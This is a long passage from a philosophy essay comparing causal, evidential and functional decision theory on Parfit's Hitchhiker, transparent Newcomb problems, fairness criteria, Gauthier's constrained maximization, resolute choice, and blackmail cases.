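Evidentialists use the "why ain'cha rich?" argument against CDT, but it also applies to EDT when the agent can see what is in the boxes. In Gibbard and Harper's version of this case, with a 99% reliable predictor, EDT and CDT agents both average $11,000. Agents who would leave the $1,000 even when they see that the other box is full average about $990,000.

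An evidentialist can answer that she meant only that one-boxing has a foreseeably better return, which is how Schwarz, a causal theorist, states the argument for it. What an agent can foresee depends on what she knows. If she can see the million, she can foresee that taking both boxes will leave her $1,000 richer, and the hitchhiker in the city can likewise foresee that refusing to pay will leave her richer. This reading makes EDT consistent, but an evidentialist who adopts it can't use the argument from success to recommend paying the driver.

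The disagreement is therefore about whose payoffs to compare.

| Agents compared | Ordinary Newcomb problem | Parfit's Hitchhiker |
|---|---|---|
| Those for whom the predictor did the same thing | Two-boxers do better by 1,000 | Refusers do better by 1,000 |
| Those who know the same things when they choose | One-boxers do better: 990,000 against 11,000 | Refusers do better by 1,000 |
| Everyone who enters the problem | One-boxers do better: 990,000 against 11,000 | Would-payers do better: −10,990 against −990,000 |

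CDT makes the comparison in the top row, EDT the one in the middle row and FDT the one in the bottom row. When Schwarz taught Newcomb's problem to undergraduates, he found that few of the one-boxers were evidentialists. Many of the one-boxers agreed that their reasoning also supported taking one box when both boxes were transparent, which suggests that they were making FDT's comparison. But their preference for that comparison isn't an argument that it is correct.

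### What makes a problem fair

A predictor could make the followers of any theory rich. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine "alphabetical decision theory", the rule of choosing the act that comes first in the alphabet. If a predictor gave a fortune to exactly the people who followed this rule, nobody would think the rule rational. A causal theorist can say that the driver favours people who would pay in the same arbitrary way.

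Yudkowsky and Soares answer with a criterion of fairness. A problem is fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in that problem, however she arrives at her choice. The alphabetical predictor is unfair because she rewards agents for how they decide, while the driver rewards anyone who would pay. Greene uses nearly the same criterion. He sets aside problems whose rewards refer to the agent's theory, and compares them to a drug trial in which someone poisons every patient who gets the drug. Those patients would do worse than patients on a placebo, but this wouldn't show that the drug doesn't work.

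Suppose a hitchhiker always chooses the act whose name comes first alphabetically. "Pay" comes before "refuse", so she would pay, and the driver rescues her. This supports the claim that the driver is fair, since even a silly rule succeeds if it leads to payment. But a single success proves little. If we rename the acts "surrender the fee" and "keep the fee", the same hitchhiker refuses and dies. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that we already know the alphabetical rule does badly in most other problems. That is a good reason to dismiss its success here, but it means that FDT, too, needs to do well across many fair problems, not just this one.

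Yudkowsky and Soares say that they haven't managed to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival theory. This is encouraging, though, as they acknowledge, a sceptic could fairly worry that they chose the problems to suit the theory. They also argue, reasonably, that critics need other grounds to reject FDT before they can explain away its success by saying that the problem rewards irrationality. On its own, that objection assumes that paying is irrational, which is what it was supposed to show.

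In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares point out a technical gap in the criterion. In a desert version of their example, a driver carries a perfect simulation of an FDT agent, works out what it would do in the city, and rescues only travellers who would do the opposite. This driver responds only to predicted acts. A CDT agent might satisfy her, but an FDT agent can't, because the simulation always does whatever the agent would do. Yudkowsky and Soares think the fair comparison is with how a CDT agent would do against a simulation of a CDT agent, but they don't know how to find such a counterpart for every unfair problem. Perhaps the criterion could require that the rewarded act be describable without mentioning any agent's theory, which would allow "pays $1,000" but exclude "differs from an FDT agent".

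A causal theorist might also dispute what counts as one problem. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that it is unfair to punish an agent in one problem for what she would do in another, for example by giving a million dollars only to agents who would two-box in Newcomb's problem. The causal theorist could say that the driver does this, because the choice at the cash machine is a separate problem, in which refusing to pay has the better outcome, and the driver abandoned people earlier because of how they would handle it.

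*A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems*, a blog post defending FDT, offers an analogy that favours the wider view. Suppose you can bet on a fair coin, winning $100 on heads and losing $10 on tails. Someone who tells you that the coin will land tails, and then criticises every theory that recommends the bet because it loses "every time", has described the problem too narrowly. The analogy is helpful but imperfect, because the bettor doesn't know how the coin will land, whereas the hitchhiker knows that she is safe. The disagreement between updateless theorists and their opponents is about whether this knowledge should narrow the problem.

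### What dominance holds fixed

Another reason causal theorists have for setting the payoffs aside is that refusing dominates paying. One act dominates another if, with the rest of the world held fixed, it is sometimes better and never worse. With the driver's decision held fixed, refusing is better than paying. Schwarz calls the underlying principle Could-Have-Done-Better: you shouldn't choose an act if you know it would leave you worse off than some alternative you can identify.

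Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this dominance argument holds the wrong things fixed. They compare imagining that the agent acts differently while an accurate prediction of the act stays the same to imagining that a working calculator shows 3,159 for 6,288 + 1,048 while the sum is still 7,336. FDT has its own version of dominance, which holds fixed how the prediction depends on the agent's decision function. For the hitchhiker, the first version compares paying after being rescued with not paying after being rescued, while FDT's version compares being rescued and paying with being left in the desert.

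| What stays fixed | Pay | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| She is in the city (CDT) | −1,000 | 0 |
| The driver judges her correctly (FDT) | −1,000 | −1,000,000 |
| The driver misjudges her (FDT) | −1,000,000 | 0 |

If the driver never makes a mistake, the last row no longer applies and paying dominates in FDT's sense. With a 99% reliable driver, each act does better in one of the two FDT rows, so neither dominates and the agent has to weigh the rows by their probabilities. In CDT's sense, refusing dominates however reliable the driver is. So causal and functional theorists who appeal to dominance are each restating their own view about what to hold fixed.

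Some two-boxers don't rely on dominance. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells give counterexamples to the causal dominance principle and defend taking both boxes with a different principle, which links rational choice to guidance and to maximising actual value.

*A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems* goes further and argues that, given two modest assumptions about preferences, no theory can satisfy three attractive principles of this general kind. EDT violates the principle that you should prefer an act now if you would prefer it however some causally independent matter turned out. The blindfolded hitchhiker violates it by agreeing to pay. FDT violates the principle that an act certain to bring a better outcome, on both a causal and an evidential reading, is preferable to one certain to bring a worse outcome. The hitchhiker violates it by paying in the city.

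CDT violates a principle that the post takes from the philosopher Jack Spencer, under which an agent shouldn't settle for a fixed outcome if her other option would leave her free to choose something better. In Spencer's example, the agent can take one of three boxes. One holds $40, and the other two hold $100 between them. If a predictor expects her to take the $40, he puts $50 in each of the other two. Otherwise, he puts all $100 in whichever of the two he expects her to leave. A CDT agent always expects at least $50 from one of these two boxes, so she passes up the $40 and nearly always gets nothing. Now suppose that, before the predictor makes his prediction, she can choose a certain $10 instead of playing. She knows she would probably get nothing by playing, so she takes the $10, although she could have played and taken the $40.

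Showing that a theory violates an attractive principle, then, isn't enough to reject it. The principle that FDT violates is still probably the hardest of the three to give up, since it applies only when the agent is certain of each act's outcome. The hitchhiker who pays also violates it nearly every time she meets the driver, because the driver nearly always rescues her. Her defence has to be that she couldn't have been rescued without violating it, which brings back the question of whose payoffs to compare.

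### Greene's success-first view

Greene tries to answer that question by treating decision theory as an experimental science that uses thought experiments. A pharmacologist changes the treatment, controls for everything else, and observes the effect on the disease. A decision theorist should likewise change one thing and observe how well agents do. But she could change either the act or the decision theory, and the results depend on which she changes.

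If a causal theorist varies the act, the experiment begins at the cash machine, when the traveller can pay. Holding fixed everything the act doesn't cause, including the rescue, she finds that paying loses $1,000. If she varies the theory, the experiment begins when the traveller can adopt one, before the driver has looked at the traveller. The theory affects what the driver sees, and therefore whether the traveller gets a ride, so travellers with a theory on which they should pay do far better. Both experiments measure causal effects, so Greene thinks a causal theorist can support paying without adopting an evidential notion of expected utility, as long as she is testing theories and not acts.

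In his original account of Newcomb's problem, Nozick specifies only that you have enormous confidence in the predictor, and that confidence doesn't determine who gets rich. Before running either experiment, Greene therefore stipulates that the agent's probabilities match the real chances. He also stipulates that she can think without limit and that the rewards aren't defined in terms of her theory. He then averages the payoffs over many imagined trials.

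He tests theories because he thinks rationality should not be a handicap. If agents do not differ in ability, belief or luck, he thinks, those who tend to do best should be the most rational. He finds a precedent in the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked people to name heads or tails and offered a prize if a partner in another room named the same side. Conventional game theory treats both answers alike, so players who follow it choose at random and win half the time. Most people say heads and do better. Schelling concluded that the best available rule is rational, however anyone justifies it.

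This will not persuade someone who thinks that rationality applies primarily to choices. According to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, most contributors to *Newcomb's Problem*, the volume that contains Greene's paper, take this orthodox view, while Greene and Chrisoula Andreou explore the idea that rationality applies primarily to dispositions to choose. An orthodox causal theorist can accept every result of Greene's second experiment and say that it measures which theory is useful to have. Greene's method clarifies the choice between the two experiments, but to accept his argument for the second, one must share his sense that a rational agent shouldn't expect to do worse because of her rationality.

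Greene also suspects that no theory does best in every suitable experiment, so a ranking of theories depends on which problems one includes. And if the prediction was made before the agent was born, her theory can't have affected it, so he thinks the experiment tests whatever produced her rather than her rationality. His view therefore supports paying a driver who reads the hitchhiker's face, but not one who relies on her birthplace or on a perfect simulation completed before her birth. An FDT agent would also pay the driver who used the simulation.

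## From a rational disposition to a rational act

Almost everyone in this debate agrees that the hitchhiker would benefit from being disposed to pay. If she could swallow a pill in the desert that made her keep her word, causal theorists and evidentialists would both advise her to take it. They disagree with Gauthier, Greene and the functional decision theorists about whether the act of paying is rational once she has been rescued and is at the cash machine, where nobody can make her hand over the $1,000.

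### Parfit's rational irrationality

According to the Self-interest Theory, it is irrational to do what you believe will be worse for you, and the supremely rational disposition is never to do so. But people can change their dispositions, for example by forming habits or reading certain books, and the theory applies to these acts too. The motorist would be better off trustworthy, so if he can make himself trustworthy, it would be irrational not to. Once he is home, paying the stranger is worse for him, so it is still irrational. Parfit calls such cases "rational irrationality".

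Parfit argues that the theory can consistently call being never self-denying supremely rational and still imply that the motorist should not be so disposed, because calling a disposition supremely rational isn't the same as telling anyone to have it. Under the theory, the motorist's aim includes being rational only if being rational is one of the things that make his life go well. A motorist who spends the night in the desert because he is never self-denying hasn't suffered from following the theory. Parfit compares such people to a patient who dies after ignoring his doctor's advice to move to a healthier climate. He therefore concludes that the theory doesn't fail in its own terms.

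Parfit illustrates rational irrationality with a robbery case that he names after the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. The police are fifteen minutes away, and even if the father complies, the robber will probably kill the whole family so that nobody can identify his car. The father drinks a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a short time. He reels about the room, saying that he loves his children and so the robber should kill them. Threats no longer work on him, and the robber can only run. Taking the drug was rational, but what the father does under its influence is crazy. Parfit concludes that an act can be irrational even if it comes from a motive that it was rational to acquire and would be irrational to lose.

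The robbery shows that a rational choice can lead to irrational acts, but it isn't a close parallel to the hitchhiker. The drug protects the man's family by making threats useless, and it would work just as well if he then lay down quietly on the carpet. The driver, however, cares whether the hitchhiker pays, and if she predicts reliably, few people get the ride without paying. Someone could accept Parfit's verdict on the drugged man and still think it rational to pay the driver.

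In *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, Adams (1989) thinks Parfit is too lenient toward the Self-interest Theory. Under the theory, dispositions as well as acts can be more or less rational, and the most rational disposition is to be never self-denying. Someone who has this disposition and can't lose it, however hard he tries, is as rational as the theory allows anyone to be, but the disposition makes his life go worse. Adams argues that this should count against the theory if it matters whether people achieve the aims it gives them. He suspects Parfit would reply that only the acts a theory recommends are relevant, but he finds that reply doubtful, since we judge people's desires and dispositions too.

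Adams's objection seems right about the theory as Parfit states it. But a defender could replace the theory's claim about dispositions with the claim that a disposition is rational if it is good for the person to have it. The objection would then no longer apply, and paying would still be irrational under the theory, because its claim about acts would not have changed.

### Gauthier's constrained maximization

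Gauthier revises the claim about acts. In *Morals by Agreement*, he contrasts a straightforward maximizer, who always does what is best for her at the time, with a constrained maximizer, who keeps her agreements with similarly disposed people even when she would gain by breaking them. According to MacIntosh's summary in *Two Gauthiers?*, it is rational to acquire the constrained disposition because it gives a person the highest utility she can in practice get from dealing with such people, and once she has acquired it, it is rational to act on it. A hitchhiker who has become trustworthy is therefore rational when she pays.

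Parfit (2001) points out in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* that the Self-interest Theory agrees with Gauthier about which dispositions to acquire. The two views differ only over whether it is rational to act on them.

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, considers which courses of action a person can choose, and argues that it is rational to keep an assurance when doing so is part of the best of them. His example is neighbours who could harvest together, but the reasoning also applies to the hitchhiker. She could give no sincere assurance and probably die, or she could give one and then pay. She would do best if she gave a sincere assurance and then refused to pay, which can happen because people change their minds. But she can't choose this as a single course of action, because to give a sincere assurance she must intend to keep it and believe that she will. The best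 course she can choose is to promise and pay, and her reason for paying at the cash machine is that it is part of that course.

One might object that she has a better reason to refuse, since by then refusing makes her life go best. But if she believes that she is rational and that refusing will be rational, she can't believe that she will pay, so she can't give the assurance. Gauthier also denies that, without an assurance to give, she is doing as well as a rational person can. Being a bad liar limits what she can do, but being rational doesn't, because a rational person uses her reasons to choose among the acts open to her, and paying is one of them.

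This explains why a hitchhiker who wants the ride needs to believe that paying will be rational, but it doesn't show that the belief is true. Gauthier attributes this reply to an objector who, he says, might be Parfit. Parfit had considered people who can become trustworthy only by coming to believe that it is rational to keep costly promises. On the Self-interest Theory, they should acquire this belief if they can. They might have to pay a hypnotist, who would also have to make them forget the visit. Similarly, a dying man who paid a hypnotist to convince him that he was healthy could keep his new belief only if he forgot how he got it.

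Gauthier originally argued from the Self-interest Theory, claiming that, by its own standard, we should replace it with his view. Parfit credits the philosopher Shelly Kagan with a reply to this argument. If the Self-interest Theory is true, Gauthier's view is false, because the two contradict each other. If the Self-interest Theory is false, it doesn't matter what it recommends that we believe. Gauthier later dropped this starting point and argued simply that we would be better off if we accepted his view. Parfit replies that this gives us a practical reason to have the belief, as the dying man has, but no evidence that it is true.

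### The coconut

Parfit's main counterexample concerns threats. Two people share a desert island, and neither can deceive the other. One of them has a bomb and has made himself into someone who always carries out his threats, which allows him to keep the other as a slave. She responds by visibly turning herself into someone who always ignores threats, which carries a small risk but will almost certainly free her. Then, in a moment of forgetfulness, he threatens to blow them both up unless she gives him a coconut. She ignores the threat and they both die. Parfit thinks it was rational for her to become someone who ignores threats, but not rational to ignore this one.

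Gauthier at first accepted that ignoring the fatal threat was rational, but later revised his principle to avoid this conclusion. Parfit responds to the revisions with new versions of the story. In one, the woman would have died earlier if she hadn't been disposed to ignore threats, so the disposition has done her more good than harm even if it kills her now. In another, a rescue party has just landed, so she would soon be free if she handed over the coconut. The table lists the principles alongside the hitchhiker's choice.

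| It is rational to act on a disposition if… | The coconut | The coconut, where the disposition once saved her life | The hitchhiker in the city |
|---|---|---|---|
| she acquired it because she reasonably expected it to make her life go better | Refuse and die | Refuse and die | Pay |
| she still has reason to believe that acquiring it made her life go better | Needn't refuse | Refuse and die | Pay |
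| she has reason to believe that having it is making her life go better now | Hand it over | Hand it over | Refuse |

Only the principle in the bottom row avoids the absurd deaths, and Parfit says that Gauthier seemed to accept it when he discussed the robbery. But this principle gives the hitchhiker no reason to pay. Being trustworthy was good for her while the driver was studying her face, but at the cash machine it costs her $1,000. She would then be better off losing the disposition, even if only until she had walked away.

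Gauthier might object that a truly trustworthy hitchhiker is unable to refuse to pay, so refusing can't be what she ought to do. Parfit answers with the coconut example again. The threat-ignorer's death doesn't become rational just because she can't bring herself to hand over the coconut. In the relevant sense she could have handed it over, because only her own disposition prevented her.

I think Gauthier could respond better by appealing to the idea of a course of action. The hitchhiker's promise and payment belong to one course, which leaves her far better off than if she had never promised. Refusing the coconut doesn't belong to any such course, because the threat-ignorer's earlier escape was a separate episode, and in this one she loses everything and gains nothing. This would separate the two cases, as most people want to do, and it fits Parfit's remark that talk of commitment makes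 sense for promises but little for threats. Parfit would still ask why a benefit that the hitchhiker already has should give her a reason to pay for it.

### Resolute choice

Put in terms of plans, Gauthier's proposal is that a person should perform an act if the best plan for her at some earlier time included it. Greene notes that the recommendation depends on which earlier time we use. The best plan is to pay if we judge it before the driver has made her prediction, but to keep the money if we judge it during the ride to the city. The proposal doesn't specify which time to use.

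In Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice (*Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, 1990), a chooser who sees that a plan is best resolves to follow it, and she later acts on that resolution even if some other act has become more attractive. Greene compares the resolution to dropping an anchor in time. The hitchhiker makes her resolution while she is talking to the driver, and at the cash machine she pays because paying was part of the plan that was best when she made it. Parfit's motorist couldn't decide to pay because he knew he wouldn't do it, but a resolute chooser knows she will, so she can decide to pay while still in the desert and honestly tell the driver so.

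The theory requires that a past resolution make a difference to what it is rational to do now. As we saw with the shepherd, Broome denies that intentions do this. Greene instead objects that a resolute chooser needs advance warning. In the usual telling of Newcomb's problem, the agent hears about the prediction only after the predictor has made it, so she has had no chance to make a resolution beforehand. She therefore takes both boxes, and usually finds the second one empty.

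The same thing can happen in the desert. Suppose the driver finds the traveller unconscious, recognises her, and knows her well enough to predict whether she would pay on waking in the city. A resolute chooser who woke in the city would have no resolution to keep, so she would refuse, and a driver who knew this would leave her there in the desert. McClennen mentions in a footnote, but doesn't develop, the idea that we might also count what a person would have resolved if she had thought about the matter.

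### Judging plans from the beginning

Greene develops a theory he calls inceptive maximization. Under this theory, an agent asks which plan would have had the best expected effects if she had adopted it at the beginning, and then does what that plan requires now, even if she never made a plan. The traveller who wakes up in the city can work out that the best plan at the beginning was to pay, so she pays.

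Why go all the way back to the beginning? It might seem enough that the act was part of the best plan at some time or other. Greene tests this weaker rule with a case that has two predictors. The later one is the psychologist who pays $1,000,000 to people he expects to turn down his thousand-dollar bill. Before him, a kinder psychologist paid $1,000,000,000 to people she expected to accept it. Both are 90% reliable. Judged from before either prediction, the plans are worth

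- accept: 0.9 × 1,000,000,000 + 0.1 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 900,101,000
- turn down: 0.1 × 1,000,000,000 + 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 100,900,000

Between the two predictions, however, the billion is already settled, and the best plan is to turn down the bill. The weaker rule therefore recommends both accepting and refusing it. Inceptive maximization recommends accepting, because it evaluates plans from before both predictions, the only standpoint that takes both into account.

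An inceptive maximizer can still learn from experience. If the hitchhiker discovers in the city that the driver picks up everyone she meets, or decides by tossing a coin, she concludes that a plan of paying would never have helped her, and she keeps the money. But when she evaluates plans from the beginning, she can't hold fixed that the driver rescued her, or a plan of paying would look like a waste of $1,000. She must keep what she knows about how the driver decides and let the rescue vary. Greene's causal notion of expected utility lets her do this, because adopting a plan at the beginning could have affected the rescue but not the driver's method.

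Greene contrasts his theory with cohesive decision theory, which Christopher Meacham set out in 2010 without endorsing. Under that theory, an agent follows the strategy that looks best given her initial credences, which on one reading are the credences she would have with no evidence. Greene objects that such an agent wouldn't know what day it was. Suppose she gives probability t to the driver's prediction being still to come, and the driver is almost perfectly reliable. Planning to pay then gains her about 1,000,000t, since the plan can influence the driver only if it comes before the prediction, and costs her about 1,000. She should adopt the plan only if t is more than about one in a thousand. If the fee were $500,000, t would have to be more than a half. It would be odd if the rationality of paying depended on how early in history the driver came along.

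The objection is good if the agent compares strategies by their effects. Meacham leaves open whether the agent should do that or treat her strategy as evidence. If she treats it as evidence, a strategy of paying is a sign that the driver predicted payment, whatever the date, and the problem does not arise. Greene can't use this solution because he has already rejected evidential expected utility.

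Greene then has to say when the beginning was. In his dissertation, he leans towards the beginning of everything, because if it were the start of the agent's life, it would matter enormously whether a predictor had studied her prospects a minute before her birth or a minute after. He later set aside predictions made before the agent's birth. The traveller whom the driver interviews pays on either view.

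### Binding oneself in the desert

Under resolute choice and inceptive maximization, the hitchhiker should honour a plan that she is free to abandon. If she could make herself unable to abandon it, she wouldn't need either theory. CDT and EDT agents would both bind themselves to pay if the driver gave them the chance. Yudkowsky and Soares argue from this that if it is rational to commit yourself to an act in advance, it should also be rational to behave, predictably, as if you had. Binding yourself takes foresight and sometimes resources, while an FDT agent simply does what she would have bound herself to do.

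*Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, a post on LessWrong, argues against this kind of step from a disposition to a choice. The post discusses Rachel, who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and Irene, who takes one and is rich. According to the post, Rachel envies the disposition that got the million into Irene's box, but not Irene's choice. She would like to have had that disposition and then taken both boxes anyway. Likewise, a would-refuser in the desert wishes she had the would-payer's face, but doesn't envy the payment. With a reliable driver, people can rarely have the face without the payment, but this fact about drivers doesn't settle which of the two it is rational to want.

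Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, accepts that an ideally rational agent would bind herself if she knew early enough what was coming, and he has some sympathy for the view that such agents need the ability to do so. But he thinks that binding turns the agent's later self into something like an automaton, who carries out the plan without considering her aims or her information. The bound hitchhiker pays, but she has no decision left to make. So even if it was rational to bind herself, that can't show what a hitchhiker who is still free to choose should decide.

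I think this correctly explains the gap in the argument, and Yudkowsky and Soares come close to conceding it.

Some philosophers say that the argument from precommitment gets its force from the argument from success, but causal decision theorists have a reply to this.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, whose account of binding Schwarz adopts, go further. They say that rational people who do badly in such cases do so because they cannot bind themselves, not because they are irrational. Greene thinks this proves too much. A hitchhiker charming enough to talk any driver into a free ride would also survive, but nobody would say that the others die because they lack charm. A traveller who can bind herself has an extra option, so she faces a different decision problem.

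Schwarz argues that a person can't tell which disposition will serve her better without knowing which predictors she will meet, so the usefulness of binding doesn't show that everyone should do it now, before meeting any driver or predictor. In a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon puts a million dollars in the opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in the ordinary Newcomb problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the demon's game, but those who have bound themselves to one-box in the ordinary problem get $1,000, and the others get $1,001,000.

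Suppose there were also a vengeful driver, equally 99% reliable, who charges nothing but rescues only people who would refuse to pay the ordinary driver. Would-payers can expect −990,000 from her and would-refusers −10,000, a difference of 980,000. With the ordinary driver, would-payers are ahead by 979,010. So it is better to be a would-payer as long as ordinary drivers are at least very slightly more common than vengeful ones. They surely are, because an ordinary driver wants $1,000 and a vengeful one has no obvious motive. A commenter on Schwarz's post made a similar point, and Schwarz replied that real people also care about integrity, reputation and one another, so everyday cooperation may support FDT less than it seems to. Both points are fair, but the commenter's is enough to make early binding a sensible bet for a selfish traveller.

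### Rewriting one's own procedure

An agent can bind herself more drastically by replacing the procedure she uses for all her decisions. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a CDT agent with this power would stop using CDT for future problems but keep using it for any Newcomb-like problem already under way.

Suppose that a CDT traveller can rewrite her decision procedure at noon, and that she picks the procedure whose adoption will have the best effects. One driver will first see her at one o'clock. By then her face will show what the new procedure would do, so the rewrite affects his prediction, and she adopts a procedure that pays him. Another driver studied her at eleven and has already decided whether to come back for her. Nothing she does at noon can affect that decision. If her credence that he will come back is p, adopting a procedure that pays him has an expected cost of 1,000p and no benefit,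 so she adopts one that refuses to pay him.

Under the new procedure, she therefore pays only drivers whose information about her comes from after noon. If the eleven o'clock driver predicts well, he foresees all of this, including the rewrite, and doesn't come back. She would still refuse to pay him if he scanned her brain at eleven but worked out his prediction at three, because the rewrite couldn't have affected the scan. She has carried over CDT's indifference to whatever she couldn't influence at noon, and she will keep it for as long as she runs the new procedure.

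An EDT traveller, by contrast, would leave herself disposed to refuse payment only to drivers whose decision she had already learned. As with the bandage, she chooses to pay the eleven o'clock driver if she doesn't yet know what he decided. An FDT traveller wouldn't want to rewrite herself for either driver, because she already pays both if their predictions depend on her decision function.

Yudkowsky and Soares count this against CDT. They expect the correct decision theory to endorse its own use. If a theory implies that agents should abandon it as soon as possible, they give it credit for exposing its own flaws but consider it a poor candidate for the standard of rational choice. They report that some causal theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept the consequence and hold that it can be rational to be inconsistent over time. This is less strange than it sounds, because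 a causal theorist who tells the hitchhiker to bind herself at noon, and to refuse to pay at three if she is unbound, is applying one standard to two different sets of options. Gauthier himself eventually concedes that, because people deliberate at different times, no account of reasons can guarantee that acting on them will always make one's life go as well as possible.

Parfit had already denied that a theory is false if it is self-effacing, meaning that it implies everyone should believe a different theory. He sees no reason to assume that the truth about rationality is simple enough to recommend itself, though we would like it to be. Kagan's argument applies here too. If CDT is true, the fact that it recommends adopting another procedure doesn't make that procedure the correct theory, and if CDT is false, its recommendation is no evidence that the procedure is correct. In any case, CDT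 recommends the procedure with the date in it, which is not FDT.

An FDT agent would not keep her decision procedure in every possible world either. Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that, as far as they know, FDT is stable in fair problems. If a traveller who follows FDT expected to meet drivers who scan people's brains and abandon anyone who follows it, she would have good reason to switch to another procedure before they arrived.

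## Altered cases that test the verdict

People also judge decision theories by their answers in particular cases. If most people who consider the hitchhiker feel that she should pay, that is some evidence against CDT and EDT. But many people who would pay the driver would take both boxes in the equivalent transparent Newcomb problem. Yudkowsky and Soares say that taking both is the most common view there, and they suspect that the vivid death and the debt to a rescuer explain the difference. If so, the intuitions are too sensitive to presentation to deserve much trust.

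### The ride without the driver

We can remove those details to see how much they contribute. Suppose that an automatic van finds the traveller unconscious in the desert, scans her brain, and carries her to the city only if it predicts that she will shred $1,000 of her own money when she wakes. Nobody asks her for a promise or does her a kindness, and nobody gains if she shreds the money. She wakes in the city and reads an accurate account of how the van works. Her payoffs haven't changed, but the pull towards giving up the money is surely weaker. If we also replace death in the desert with a loss of $1,000,000 from her bank account, the case is practically the same as Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes.

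After these changes, the case for using the shredder rests mostly on the argument that travellers who would use it usually wake up in the city and the others usually die. Someone who finds that argument convincing should use the shredder, but she can't count her warm feelings about the driver as separate evidence for it.

The intuition about the boxes isn't necessarily the reliable one. The contents of ordinary boxes don't depend on predictions of what people will do with them, and $1,000 in plain sight looks free. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they feel some of this temptation. When they imagine two full boxes, it seems to them that an agent "could" break free of the prediction and take everything. They answer that 99 out of 100 people inclined to do so will find the second box empty.

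Gauthier's account of assurances also gives a respectable reason to treat the cases differently. On his account, paying is rational because it completes a course of action that began with a sincere promise. Neither the person in front of the boxes nor the traveller in the van has promised anything. A follower of Gauthier could therefore pay the driver and keep her money out of the shredder without being swayed by a framing effect.

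People disagree about the original case, and critics of FDT have looked for cases in which its reasoning leads to something hardly anyone would do.

### A threat already made

In one of Schwarz's examples, a woman has done something that would ruin her if it became public. A blackmailer will keep quiet in return for a single payment of $1. He predicts people's responses extremely reliably, though not infallibly, and seldom threatens anyone who would refuse. She is certain she will never be in this position again, so refusing wouldn't discourage future blackmailers. Under CDT and EDT she pays, because losing $1 is better than ruin. Under FDT she refuses, because people who would refuse hardly ever receive threats.

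Schwarz calls this recommendation insane because the woman is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it. He concedes that this isn't much of an objection, since neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. He takes the same view of leaving the $1,000 behind in the transparent Newcomb problem, so his verdicts are consistent.

The example works only if the blackmailer predicts almost perfectly. Suppose that ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and that the blackmailer predicts both payers and refusers correctly with probability r. Someone who would pay then expects to lose $1 × r, and someone who would refuse expects to lose $1,000,000 × (1 − r). Refusing is the better policy only if r is above about 99.9999%. If the blackmailer were 99% reliable, like the standard driver, refusing would cost $10,000 on average and paying would cost 99 cents, so an FDT agent would pay.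 A commenter on Schwarz's post objected that he had overlooked this. Schwarz replied that his argument requires only that an FDT agent would refuse some possible blackmailer who is reliable enough but not perfect.

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar case in which the demand is $1,000. A blackmailer has written a program that will publish a secret, costing both him and his victim $1,000,000. Once it is running, only the victim's payment can stop it, so he starts it only if he predicts that she will pay. If he wrongly starts it against 0.09% of refusers, a refuser loses $900 on average and a payer loses $1,000. An FDT agent therefore refuses, even when she has the letter in her hand and the program is running. If the error rate were 0.11%, refusing would cost $1,100 on average and she would pay. (The paper prints 0.011%, which must be a slip, because the break-even rate is 0.1%.)

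The hitchhiker's driver does not need to be nearly this accurate. Being disposed to pay her is worthwhile even if she predicts correctly only slightly more than half the time, because the hitchhiker risks a small fee for a better chance of avoiding a huge loss. Refusing blackmail risks a huge loss to save a small fee, so it makes sense only if the loss almost never happens.

Heighn, in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1* (2023), defends refusing to pay in an even more extreme version by the blogger omnizoid, where the chance that the blackmailer will threaten someone who wouldn't pay is one in a googol (10^100). Heighn argues that an almost certain loss of $1 is much worse than a one in a googol chance of losing $1,000,000. But he notes that the description could also mean that the blackmailer threatens everyone and almost everyone happens to pay. Refusing would then prevent no threats, so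 an FDT agent would pay the dollar.

Heighn answers the complaint that the threat has already arrived by saying that the victim's decision first occurs in the blackmailer's head, when he predicts it. A commenter on LessWrong went further and argued that a victim who refuses is very likely a hypothetical version of herself, whom the blackmailer is only imagining. Schwarz responds that he is sure he is real and that nothing he could do would make him hypothetical. He seems right. The defender of refusal has a stronger argument if she admits that this victim will be ruined and appeals to the average outcome for everyone the blackmailer might have threatened.

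Schwarz has another explanation for why defying a blackmailer can seem sensible. A proud victim might prefer mutual ruin to giving in. CDT would then recommend refusing, because that is best by her own standards, and blackmailers who knew this would leave her alone. Schwarz says that if he were designing an agent to succeed in a world like ours, it would follow CDT and care about others. But pride, like the hitchhiker's gratitude, changes the payoffs, so the proud victim's case doesn't show what someone without pride should do.

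### Paying for good news

Since FDT recommends paying the driver and refusing the blackmailer, a willingness to pay can't be what makes a theory good. A case called XOR blackmail, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from a 2015 paper by Soares and Fallenstein, shows this more directly, because there it is EDT that tells the agent to pay. ("XOR" is the logician's term for "exactly one of the two".)

A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who never lies and never errs finds out whether the rumour is true, and predicts whether she would pay him $1,000 if she received a certain letter. He sends the letter only if either she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and won't pay. She receives the letter, which explains all this.

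Under EDT she pays, because she reasons that if she pays, she has no termites and loses only $1,000, while if she refuses, she has termites and loses $1,000,000. Under CDT she refuses, because paying has no effect on termites. Under FDT she also refuses, because her decision affects whether the predictor sends the letter but not whether her house is infested.

If a thousand homeowners would pay and a thousand would refuse, and 100 houses in each group have termites, the predictor sends letters to the 900 would-payers without termites and collects $900,000. Among the would-refusers, he sends letters only to the 100 with termites and collects nothing. Both groups suffer the same termite damage, but the would-payers have also lost the money they sent him.

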